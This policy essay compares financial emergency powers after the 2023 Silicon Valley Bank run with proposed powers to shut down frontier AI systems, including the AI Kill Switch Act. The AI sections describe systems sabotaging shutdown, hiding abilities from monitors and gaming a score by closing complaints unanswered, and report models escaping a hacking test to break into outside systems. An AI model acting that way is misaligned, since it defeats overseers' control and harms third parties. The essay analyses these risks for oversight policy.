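In 2020 Congress granted new emergency powers two weeks after the President declared an emergency, but in March 2023 officials had one weekend to act. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), the sixteenth-largest American bank, announced a loss on a Wednesday evening, and regulators closed it that Friday morning.

SVB took deposits from start-up companies and the venture capital firms that fund them. Its deposits grew faster than these customers' demand for loans, so it bought long-term, government-backed bonds. The Fed then raised interest rates by about 4.5 percentage points, and the old bonds lost value because new ones paid more. Scott and Kortje (2025), in *Lender of Last Resort*, report that at the end of 2022 SVB held bonds that it valued at $91.3 billion on its books but could have sold for only $76.2 billion. That $15.1 billion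 loss was almost as large as the bank's $16 billion of capital.

Accounting rules let a bank record such bonds at cost if it intends to keep them until they mature. If it sells some, it normally has to recognize the loss on all of them. SVB could therefore look sound only as long as it did not have to sell these bonds to raise cash. About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, so most of its customers had reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

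### From Wednesday evening to Monday morning

| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 8 March, evening | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it has sold and a plan to raise $2.25 billion of capital |
| Thursday 9 March | Depositors ask for $42 billion |
| Thursday, 3 p.m. | The Fed's Board reportedly learns of the run |
| Thursday, 7 p.m. | The Fed's transfer system closes before SVB can deliver more collateral |
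| Friday 10 March, 11:15 a.m. | California's bank regulator closes SVB |
| Friday, 1 p.m. | Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen meets the heads of the Fed and the FDIC by video |
| Sunday 12 March, afternoon | New York's regulator closes Signature Bank |
| Sunday, 6:15 p.m. | The Treasury, the Fed and the FDIC announce the rescue |
| Monday 13 March, morning | Depositors at both banks can withdraw all their money |

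The time of Yellen's meeting comes from Kitco's *Tech pressure, Yellen everywhere* (2023), and most of the others from Scott and Kortje.

The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* reports that depositors withdrew "over $40 billion" on Thursday and that SVB expected to lose more than $100 billion on Friday. Together, these sums exceed four-fifths of the deposits it held at the end of 2022. The California regulator's closure order, quoted by Fortune (2023), says the bank ended Thursday with a cash balance of minus $958 million.

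In May 2026 the FDIC (2026) published a day-by-day study of the runs based on individual transactions. As American Banker reported, SVB and Signature each lost more than half their deposits between 7 and 17 March, mostly by wire transfer, with much of the money leaving in three business days.

SVB spent Thursday afternoon trying to borrow, first asking the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco for $20 billion. The Home Loan Banks, a network of regional lenders that Congress created in 1932, have to borrow money before they can lend it, unlike the Fed. It was already midday in California, too late to raise that much. According to Fox Business' *How the last-ditch effort to save Silicon Valley Bank failed*, the Home Loan Bank offered a smaller loan and SVB turned it down.

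SVB next asked the Home Loan Bank to move $20 billion of collateral to the Fed. The Home Loan Bank first had to recalculate how much collateral it needed for the loans SVB already owed. SVB then turned to BNY Mellon, which held government bonds for it. BNY Mellon agreed to work past its own deadline, but the Fed required a test transfer first. There was no time for one before the Fed closed at 7 p.m., and the Fed did not stay open later. The bonds arrived on Friday morning, but by then SVB needed five times as much.

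Scott and Kortje argue that SVB was still solvent and that the Fed failed as a lender of last resort. They are persuasive about the delays but less so about solvency. By their own estimate, SVB would have needed a loan of about $101 billion to meet all of Friday's withdrawal requests. Its $76 billion of bonds could not have secured that much at market value, so the Fed would also have had to accept some of SVB's business loans, which take longer to pledge. By April 2025 the FDIC expected to lose $19.7 billion on the bank. The failure itself probably caused some of that loss, but its size suggests that SVB had little capital left.

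### The two powers officials used

The systemic risk exception freed the FDIC from the requirement to resolve SVB and Signature in the cheapest way, so it could protect all their depositors, including the uninsured. It moved the deposits to two temporary banks that it ran, and the Fed lent those banks about $179 billion through the discount window so they could pay customers who wanted to leave. The FDIC guaranteed the loans. Scott and Kortje think this may have been the first time it used its long-standing general power to issue obligations for such a guarantee.

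The Fed created the Bank Term Funding Program under Section 13(3) for banks that were still open. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Term Funding Program (BTFP) and Other Federal Reserve Support* records that the Board unanimously found circumstances "unusual and exigent". Scott and Kortje note that the program was the first under Section 13(3) only for banks. Dodd-Frank's ban on rescuing a single company did not block the program because any bank sound enough to use the discount window's main lending program could apply.

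The program lent against government-backed bonds at face value. Suppose a bank owned a bond with a face value of $100 that would sell for $85. The discount window would lend at most $85 against it, but the new program lent the full $100 for up to a year. The bond's market value did not cover the last $15, so the Fed also had a claim on the bank's other assets, and the Treasury pledged $25 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund against losses.

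Lending peaked at $168 billion. If every borrower had defaulted and had no other assets to seize, and the bonds securing the loans had been worth 85 percent of their face value, the shortfall would have been about $25 billion. The Treasury's pledge was therefore large enough to cover a very bad outcome.

| | Systemic risk exception | Bank Term Funding Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefited | All depositors at SVB and Signature | 1,804 borrowing institutions |
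| Size | About $208 billion of deposits, including insured ones | Peak of $168 billion outstanding |
| Cost | $16.3 billion, by the FDIC's 2023 estimate, to be recovered from other banks | No loss; about $9 billion of interest and other income received |
| End | Late March 2023 for most depositors, when other banks took over their accounts | No new loans after 11 March 2024; all repaid by 7 March 2025 |

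The program's usage figures come from *The Federal Reserve's Response to the 2023 Banking Turmoil* (Arseneau, Klee and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Fed staff. The Federal Reserve's *Periodic Report* (2025) confirms the income and the absence of losses. The staff paper also reports $760 billion in total loans, but banks often replaced one loan with another, so the peak amount outstanding is a better measure of the program's size.

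The Fed set the program's interest rate slightly above what markets expected its overnight rate to average over the next year. In December 2023 investors began to expect rate cuts, and the program's rate fell below the rate the Fed paid banks on their deposits. Banks could then profit by borrowing from the program and leaving the money on deposit at the Fed. New lending reached $78 billion in one week in January 2024, long after the panic. The loophole was a design error, and the Fed took several weeks to correct it, setting a minimum rate on 24 January. But the program stopped lending on the date announced at the start, whereas the Fed extended many of its 2008 programs.

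### What officials could not do that weekend

Officials announced the rescue just over two days after SVB closed. The Senate would have needed four or five days even under the fast procedure that Congress wrote in 2010 for guarantees of bank debt. Scott and Kortje conclude that passing a joint resolution in time would have been impracticable. Officials therefore had to rely on standing authority for anything they did before Monday.

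Arseneau and colleagues estimate that at most about $1.85 trillion of uninsured deposits at small and midsize banks were at risk of a run. Scott and Kortje count runs on 21 banks besides SVB, two of which failed. The rescue did not immediately restore confidence, as bank share indexes still fell about 10 percent on the Monday after the announcement. The Fed's staff believe that the two measures together helped avert a systemic crisis, but say their effects are extremely difficult to separate.

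In the first week, banks borrowed only $11.9 billion from the new program, while discount window lending rose from under $10 billion to about $153 billion. The Fed's ordinary lending power therefore supplied most of the early cash. The emergency program probably helped more by reassuring depositors that their banks could raise money without selling bonds at a loss than by lending, much as the Fed's promise to buy corporate bonds had reassured investors in 2020.

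The powers Congress had removed mattered most for First Republic, which had $213 billion in assets. Since 2010, officials have been able to use the systemic risk exception only after a bank fails. On 13 March, a customer with $1 million at SVB was fully protected because SVB had closed, but a customer with the same sum at First Republic was insured for only $250,000 because that bank was still open. First Republic's deposits fell from $176 billion at the end of 2022 to $74 billion at the end of March.

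Eleven large banks deposited $30 billion in First Republic on 16 March. The *Joint Statement by the Department of the Treasury, Federal Reserve, FDIC* (2023) called this "most welcome". First Republic also borrowed as much as $109 billion from the discount window, and it then paid more interest on its emergency loans than it earned on its assets. Regulators seized it on 1 May and sold it to JPMorgan at an expected cost to the FDIC of $15.8 billion.

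A guarantee in mid-March might have kept deposits at First Republic, and the bank would then not have needed those expensive loans. But the guarantee would not have raised the low return on the bank's old assets, so the bank might still have failed, only more slowly. It would also have protected shareholders and managers, as the help for Citigroup did in 2008. Congress restricted the exception partly to prevent that from happening again.

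Guaranteeing all bank deposits would have removed the difference between the two customers. A trade group for midsize banks asked regulators to insure every deposit for two years. On 21 March Yellen told bankers that the government could protect depositors again if runs on smaller banks threatened to spread. The next day she told senators that she had not considered insuring all deposits without approval from Congress, and bank shares fell. She had no authority to promise depositors that their money was safe at a bank that was still open, though she could suggest that the government would rescue depositors of the next bank to fail.

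### Who became less careful

Scott and Kortje report that SVB's ten largest depositors had $1.3 billion each on average. Such customers learned from the rescue that they can leave sums that large in a risky bank and still get everything back. A research note republished by Finadium, a consultancy that follows securities lending, criticizes the lending program on similar grounds, arguing that banks have less reason to protect themselves against rising interest rates if they think the Fed will lend against bonds at face value whatever the bonds are worth.

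Officials had tried to limit both effects. They did not protect shareholders or some of the banks' bondholders, and they removed the senior managers. The lending program accepted only bonds that a bank already owned on 12 March 2023. This rule kept banks from exploiting the program by buying a bond for $85 and immediately borrowing $100 against it, but banks could still expect another such program in the future.

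The critics are right that the rescue weakened large depositors' incentive to be careful. But these depositors had given very little warning. According to Banking Dive's summary of the FDIC study, the largest depositors were by far the most likely to run, while fully insured ones generally stayed. The big depositors had left their money at SVB for months while its bonds lost value, then withdrew it almost at once. Stock analysts gave little warning either. At the start of March, 12 rated the parent company's shares a "buy", 11 a "hold" and one a "sell".

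Supervision also failed, which is a problem for Timothy Geithner's argument that strict regulators can offset the moral hazard of a safety net. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* reports that examiners found weaknesses in how SVB managed interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding until November 2022. SVB's supervisors were lax under the narrower powers Congress had left in 2010, which doesn't fit very well with the explanation Marcus Stanley might give, that regulators become lax when they expect a rescue. The Fed's review attributes the failure to slow, consensus-driven supervision and looser rules for banks of SVB's size.

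### Permission to lend and the ability to lend

The Fed needed no new legal authority to lend to SVB on Thursday, because the discount window had been open to banks for a century. But SVB had not placed enough of its collateral with the Fed. At the end of 2022 it had pledged enough to borrow $5.3 billion, and the Fed's review found that it had no workable plan for raising cash under stress.

According to Arseneau and colleagues, a bank that has its documents and collateral ready can receive money in as little as 15 minutes. When the new program opened, only about half of the country's roughly 9,800 deposit-taking institutions had an account for borrowing at the discount window. The program opened quickly because the Fed reused the discount window's accounts and procedures.

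The lender also has to prepare. On Thursday the Fed closed its transfer system on time, and SVB missed the cutoff. Scott and Kortje report that the Fed kept the system open late for Signature on Friday. Officials had the legal discretion to extend the hours on both days, but the Board had reportedly learned of SVB's run only four hours before Thursday's deadline. The Government Accountability Office's *Federal Home Loan Banks* (2024) found that existing agreements between the Home Loan Banks and the Fed helped Signature and First Republic transfer collateral. SVB failed before it could arrange a transfer.

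Preparation has limits as well. Bank Director's *Who's Afraid of the Discount Window?* (2024) argues that the window probably would not have saved these banks, and points out that First Republic borrowed heavily and failed anyway. But the loans kept First Republic open for seven weeks after SVB closed, which gave regulators time to arrange a sale to JPMorgan before seizing the bank. They did not need the systemic risk exception.

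Banks also neglect to prepare because they never expect to use the window. Borrowing from it still carries a stigma. *Central Bank Lending Lessons from the 2023 Bank Crisis* (Sablik, 2024) quotes William Demchak, the head of the large bank PNC, who said at a Brookings Institution event after the runs that if you borrow for any purpose but a test, "you effectively have told the world you failed".

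Banks that need cash therefore often go to a Home Loan Bank first, as SVB did. The Congressional Research Service's *Lenders of Next-to-Last and Last Resort* (2023) notes that those loans carry less stigma but arrive more slowly. That trade-off is reasonable in an ordinary month, but SVB lost several hours to it on the day it most urgently needed cash.

### Preparing for the next run

The Fed has since made the window easier to use. In September 2026 its vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said that an online portal now handles 60 percent of discount window loans, so many banks no longer have to telephone to borrow. *Fed's discount window supports market liquidity, Jefferson says* (Saphir, 2026) reports that he also stressed the importance of letting banks pledge Treasury securities late in the day and receive a loan the same day. That would directly help a bank in SVB's position. *Fed's Jefferson*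 (Campbell, 2026) reports that the reforms also include closer coordination with the Home Loan Banks.

The Fed's supervisors have been moving in a different direction. *Fed fractures post-SVB consensus on emergency liquidity* (Kirkel and Xiao, January 2026) reports that new supervisory principles favor funding from the Home Loan Banks over preparing to use the discount window. The two policies can coexist if collateral moves between the lenders within minutes. If it doesn't, the new principles encourage banks to rely on the Home Loan Banks, which could not raise $20 billion for SVB on a Thursday afternoon.

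Regulators could instead reward banks for preparing to borrow from the Fed. Large banks must hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a period of withdrawals, and regulators could let them count part of what they are ready to borrow toward that requirement. SVB's history suggests that this would change banks' behavior. It had never signed up for another Fed lending facility, which exchanges cash for government bonds overnight. Scott and Kortje attribute this to the cost and to examiners indicating that access would not count toward the bank's liquidity requirements.

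Jeffrey Lacker, an economist who wrote in 1999 about central banks' trouble in refusing to lend and later ran the Richmond Fed, calls it "unwise" to count unused borrowing capacity toward the requirements (Koroes, 2026, *Former Richmond Fed chief to oppose discount window reform*). His concern is reasonable, because a bank that counts a future Fed loan among its defenses may hold less cash, and the Fed would find it harder to refuse the loan. Partial credit, tied to collateral that the bank has already pledged and tested, would reduce that risk while still giving banks a reason to prepare.

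The Bank of England has applied the same idea outside banking. In September 2022 a fall in British government bonds, known as gilts, forced pension funds to find cash quickly. The funds sold gilts to raise it, which pushed prices down further. The Bank had no standing facility for lending to them directly, so it bought gilts itself. In January 2025 it opened applications for a new facility that will lend cash to pension funds, insurers and similar investment funds against their gilts. Firms apply and complete the legal and technical work in advance. The Bank decides when to start lending, and it intends to do so only when severe trouble in the gilt market threatens financial stability.

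A loan ends when the borrower repays, so the Bank doesn't need an exit plan as it did for the gilts it bought in 2022. The Bank also learns from the sign-up process which firms might need to borrow and whether their systems work. The Fed would have to open a Section 13(3) program, with the Treasury Secretary's approval, to lend to pension funds and insurers in this way. The British facility is narrower than Section 13(3) because it accepts only gilts as collateral. An insurer whose money was in corporate bonds would still need a new program.

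## Drafting emergency powers over AI systems in advance

Congress has not passed a law that expressly lets an official shut down a dangerous AI system. In June 2026 the Commerce Department caused a shutdown anyway by stretching an export law. Lawmakers in Washington and London have proposed powers written for this purpose. They face the same choices as the drafters of financial emergency powers: what must happen before officials may act, who decides, whom the power covers and when it ends.

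The systems at issue are large AI models, which companies train on huge amounts of data and run for customers over the internet. Training produces billions of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model.

### An export law used as an off switch

On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours, as the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

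Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that keep a model from giving dangerous help. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other companies' public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but it also said that the letter gave no details of the government's concern, which made that concern hard for anyone to test.

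Export rules let the Commerce Department send a single company a letter requiring it to get a license, without public notice or comment. Before the Fable letter, the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains how poorly the rules fit that use. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, yet it restricted foreigners of every nationality. Inside the United States, the rules apply when a company releases technology to a foreigner, but a customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code. The department had also long treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

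The department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enormous numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. The Treasury had a stronger legal basis in 2008, when it used its currency fund to guarantee money market funds, because the law gave the Secretary wide discretion over that fund.

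Other statutes fit AI systems no better. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President restrict many foreign transactions in a declared emergency, but it exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close facilities for wire communication during a war or the threat of one. A government lawyer might argue that this covers a data center, but Congress was thinking of telegraph and telephone lines.

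Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues for acting first and settling the technical merits later. That is a good argument for a short order, but it does not explain why the company should receive no written account of the danger. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown in an emergency. Lieu's office posted a draft dated 13 July, and press accounts of the introduced bill match its main thresholds, deadlines and fines.

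At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January. If it isn't, someone will have to reintroduce it, though Lieu will be in the House Democratic leadership by then. He plans to release a separate bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure by the end of the year, as Saxena (2026) reports in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*.

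### What must have happened

The Secretary may issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident has occurred". The bill lists four kinds.

| Covered incident | Must it cause damage? |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down | No |
| Conduct the developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage | Yes |
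| A system concealing an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No |
| Loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | No |

The trigger therefore sets strict limits on timing but only loose ones on severity. Suppose a company tells an AI program to resolve customers' complaints, and the program instead closes them unanswered because that improves its score. The company did not intend that goal, so under the bill's wording it has lost control of the program. The main safeguard is a separate requirement that the ordered action be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. A court would probably not accept a nationwide shutdown as a proportionate response to unanswered complaints.

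Requiring an incident to trigger emergency powers gives a court something definite to check, unlike the "unusual and exigent circumstances" standard for the Fed's loans. But the government may learn of the incident late, because a company has up to 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it. Silicon Valley Bank closed less than two days after announcing a loss. If an AI system caused damage about that quickly, the report could arrive after the emergency was over.

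### One official decides

The Homeland Security Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom could veto an order. This avoids the problem the Fed had with Bear Stearns, when one governor's absence would have blocked the loan without a special exception. But it also means that a single mistaken or partisan official could switch off a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

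Consultation adds information but provides little independent check, because the President can fire all three officials. The rules for closing a large financial firm require votes from two boards whose members the President cannot quickly replace with allies. No comparable board exists for AI. One option is to let the Secretary act alone for the first few days and require a second official's written consent after that. This would not delay the initial response but would still require someone else to review the evidence.

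Most of the government's technical knowledge is also elsewhere. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the National Security Agency (NSA) as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models. Under the bill, the NSA's view would reach the Secretary only through the Director of National Intelligence, unless the Secretary asked for it.

### Which companies and which models

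The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or similar connection and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

These thresholds spare small firms, but each has a drawback. If cloud prices fall by a fifth, a system that cost $120 million to develop would cost $96 million at the new prices, and it could fall outside the law without becoming any safer. The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so Congress should specify whether "such technology" means each model separately or all of a company's large models together. If it means each model separately, a model released in June would not be covered until the following January at the earliest, because it has no revenue from the previous year.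 Companies replace their best models every few months, so the law would miss the newest and most capable ones. If it means all the models together, a new model from an established company would be covered at once.

The Secretary must update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year thereafter. These updates could fix both problems, much as the Fed's 2015 rule defined "broad-based", but the Secretary would have to spot the gap before the emergency. The text does not provide for similar updates to the definition of an incident.

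### Challenging an order, and ending it

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the system stays off in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The company may also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. Congress gave judges 24 hours in the procedure for liquidating a large financial firm, but that is too little time for a serious review of an AI incident. A deadline of two or three weeks would be more useful, since the June shutdown lasted less than three weeks and a court on an ordinary schedule might not have heard arguments by then.

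Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. The higher fine would ruin a company that earns $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year takes in more than $20 million a day, so it could keep the system running, pay the fine and still have revenue left over. Fines alone would not deter the largest companies, but the Attorney General could also sue, and they would probably take the threat of a court injunction more seriously.

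The bill sets no end date for the power or for orders issued under it. Making the power permanent is sensible, because a standing authority with an expiry date tends to lapse in years without a crisis. An open-ended order is harder to defend. The bill does not state what a company must fix before it may restart. It requires the Secretary to report to Congress on each order but sets no deadline for the report.

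Under Bruce Ackerman's plan for emergency powers, each renewal is harder to get than the last. Congress could adapt this plan for orders that shut down AI systems. An order could expire after a week unless a second official agreed to extend it, and after a month unless a court did. A company might wait out a short order without fixing anything, so the officials deciding whether to renew it would need access to the company's tests.

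### Three cases under the bill

Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, OpenAI disclosed that its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped an isolated test of their hacking skills and broken into another company's systems. The bill excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the new power.

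The government's lawyers could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and that a test is no longer controlled once it reaches a stranger's computers. But the company could rely instead on the phrase "other structured testing", which has no such condition. A wholly unreleased model would raise another difficulty, because the bill applies to companies that offer the technology to others.

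The exclusion is useful because companies ought to test whether their models will deceive or resist them, and they will test less if every alarming result counts as an incident. Congress could keep the exclusion but end it once a system affects a person or computer outside the test. Unreleased models would need their own rule, since a company's most capable system is often one it has not yet sold.

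The June jailbreak is an example of a credible warning with no incident yet. Outside researchers had shown that someone might misuse the model, but nobody had established that anyone had done serious harm with it. The Secretary could argue that a jailbroken model is out of control because it pursues a goal its developer did not intend, but that argument would fail while the only evidence came from structured testing. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors' announcement, describes a broader power to order the shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", whereas the bill's text requires that something has already gone wrong.

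The bill uses the words "credible risk" in the part about what companies must be able to do. There, the Secretary must consider requiring graduated responses to such a risk, from slowing a system down to switching it off. Drafters could move that scale into the emergency power, so that a credible warning would justify a mild or brief restriction and an actual incident a shutdown.

As written, the bill would also leave the export rules unchanged, so a government that had a warning but no incident could send another letter like the one in June. Congress would need to make the new procedure the only way to issue such orders. Otherwise, officials would still have reason to stretch the old law whenever the new one was inconvenient.

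**A model whose weights others already hold.** Some developers publish their weights, and thieves may copy the weights of others. The bill can make a company stop running its own service, but that doesn't stop anyone else from running a copy of the model. The bill also misses much of the hosting business. If ten unrelated companies each earn $200 million a year from running the same published model, they earn $2 billion in total, but none of them meets the revenue test. After a theft, a shutdown order could even be counterproductive, because it would cut off the developer's customers while the thief kept using the model.

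No wording of an emergency power can guarantee that a particular AI model stops running everywhere. Officials could order every large data center in the country to stop running it, but compliance would be slow to check and the order would not reach foreign data centers. Defensive measures, such as warning likely victims and fixing the flaws that the model can exploit, would probably be more useful in an emergency, but an authority limited to shutdowns would not help officials take them.

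### European and British versions

The European Union already has a standing power under Article 93 of its AI Act, by which the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties it helps enforce took effect. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with those duties.

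The Commission may act when it finds this "necessary and appropriate", so it does not have to wait for an incident. But its normal route is slower than this suggests, because it can request documents, evaluate the model and hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests any measures. The Act sets no timetable for an emergency. It also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it would be hard to apply to the OpenAI case too.

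A provider that ignores a request faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, or 75 days of the maximum American fine. Because the European maximum rises with turnover, it should deter large companies better during a short emergency.

In Britain, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding a shutdown power to a cybersecurity bill, with support from members of several parties. His amendment, UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would have allowed ministers to create a power to shut down data centers or the AI systems in them. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. This is a sensible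 middle position because it requires a compromise to have occurred but lets ministers act before it causes a catastrophe.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act, Article 93 | British amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In committee | In force | Government opposed |
| Trigger | An incident has occurred | Necessary and appropriate | A compromised network and a catastrophic risk |
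| Who decides | One Secretary, after consulting two officials | European Commission | One minister |
| Main target | Company offering the model | Company providing the model | Data center, or AI system in it |
| Report to legislators | Required, no deadline | No specific report on each request | Within seven days |

The amendment prepares for emergencies better than the American bill does. It would require data centers to hold regular emergency exercises and keep secure channels open to the minister. After a shutdown, they would have to report what happened and take steps to prevent a repeat before reopening. The failed attempt to move Silicon Valley Bank's collateral showed how much damage an untested procedure can do. The American bill requires companies to maintain a shutdown capability but does not require them to practice using it.

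The amendment lets the High Court cancel requirements and order compensation when ministers use their enforcement powers against an operator suspected of breaking the rules. It does not clearly give the same remedy to an operator who obeys a shutdown order at once, who would have to rely on ordinary judicial review. An operator who complies should also have a clear claim for compensation.

Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar measure in the House of Lords, calling it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea in September. *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". Ministers argued that blocking a model in Britain would do little if the same system remained available elsewhere.

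That is a strong objection to relying on the power, but a weaker one to having it. A British order could not stop an attack run from another country, but it could stop one run from a data center near London. It could also cut a malfunctioning system off from British power companies or hospitals. The United States has wider reach because many of the leading developers are based there. The June letter cut off customers worldwide from two models within hours.

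In October the British government put forward its own amendment. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Inspections could warn ministers of a serious danger, but they would still need authority to act on it, such as a shutdown power. The bill already has a clause on national security directions to regulated companies. In committee the Liberal Democrat David Chadwick tried to add an explicit power to make these companies disable hardware or software (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 43*, 2026). Without such wording, a minister in a crisis may have to argue that a general direction can require this.

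### Asking companies to stop

Officials who have no clear authority over AI companies can still make requests of them. In early December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects banking and private messages. In *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, Faisal (2026) writes that the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it. VandeHei reported that the government had known since the summer of unexpectedly fast progress at three companies, and that it was unclear whether all of them had paused.

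In *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, Barrett (2026) reported on 8 December that the agency disputed accounts of a requested pause. Three days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had issued a joint statement that announced no pause, though they said they had restricted access to their findings. The public therefore cannot tell exactly what the government asked for or what the companies did.

An advantage of a request is that it can rest on a warning alone and cover research long before there is a product. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow neither, because a worrying mathematical result is not a covered incident. A request can also stay secret, which matters when an announcement would show foreign governments where to look. VandeHei calls the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking".

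He also compares it to "a secret regulatory regime", and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. With a request, there is no order for a company to appeal and no report for Congress to read. It binds only companies that agree to it, so one that pauses may lose ground to one that doesn't. Compliance may not be very voluntary either, because after June every AI company knew that the government could switch off its products with a letter, much as the banks that took public capital in October 2008 knew that their regulators were watching.

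A statute could keep most of the speed and some of the secrecy. Congress could let officials order a short pause in a narrowly defined kind of research, provided they gave the company written reasons and told the intelligence committees within a week. The order would apply equally to every company doing the same work. It would carry more risk than a request because officials could use it to suppress research they merely found inconvenient, which is a reason to keep the definition narrow and the pause short.

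### How far the comparison with finance holds

"The AI Power Paradox", a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board. The board, modeled on the way financial authorities try to keep a local crisis from spreading, would bring national regulators together to deal with serious disruptions caused by AI.

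Financial crises are a good comparison for monitoring AI, because in both fields trouble can cross borders within hours and firms know much more than their regulators. They are a poorer guide to emergency powers, because the best-known financial ones give firms something they want. An AI company that has lost control of a system never has to ask the government to shut the system down, whereas a bank that is running out of cash eventually has to ask the Fed for a loan, even if fear of stigma makes it wait.

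Banks that expect a rescue may take more risk beforehand, while AI companies that expect a shutdown have reasons both to be more careful and to hide their mistakes. Suppose a company earns $10 million a day from a system and discovers an incident. It expects a 20 percent chance of a 30-day shutdown if it reports the incident, which is an expected loss of $60 million. If it stays silent for 100 days and the government finds out, the fine could reach $200 million. Even with the maximum fine, staying silent has a lower expected cost than reporting if the chance of discovery is below 30 percent.

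The bill reduces this temptation a little by requiring the Secretary to consider voluntary disclosure when setting a fine and forbidding the Secretary to release the confidential information that companies submit. Congress could go further by promising that a prompt report would normally lead to the mildest adequate measure. It could also make incidents harder to hide by protecting employees who report them or placing outside inspectors in the companies.

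Officials' incentives differ as well. The Fed and the Treasury put public money at risk in a rescue, and somebody eventually counts the losses. When an official orders a shutdown, the company loses money and its customers lose time. Everyone will know whom to blame if the official waits and people die, but if the official acts needlessly, nobody may ever be able to prove that the danger was small. Compensating companies and customers for mistaken orders would put some of the cost on the public budget, though it might also make officials hesitate when they should act.

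Practical readiness matters even more for an AI shutdown than for an emergency loan. A promise to lend can calm a market before any money moves, as it did in 2020, but announcing a shutdown does not stop an AI system that is already causing harm. Engineers have to stop it, using a method that works even if the system interferes.

The bank holiday of 1933 is a closer precedent than the rescues of 2008. On 6 March President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country by considerably stretching a 1917 law about trading with the enemy. Congress approved the closure three days later, and on 13 March the government began letting banks it judged sound reopen. Depositors went a week without their money, but they knew there was a process for ending the holiday. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for shutting systems down but has no process for restarting them.

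Geithner's cycle, in which officials lose a power because they used it, could also apply to AI shutdowns. A rich company and perhaps hundreds of millions of users would remember what they lost in a shutdown, so Congress might well narrow the power soon afterward.

### Favoritism, mistakes and dependent services

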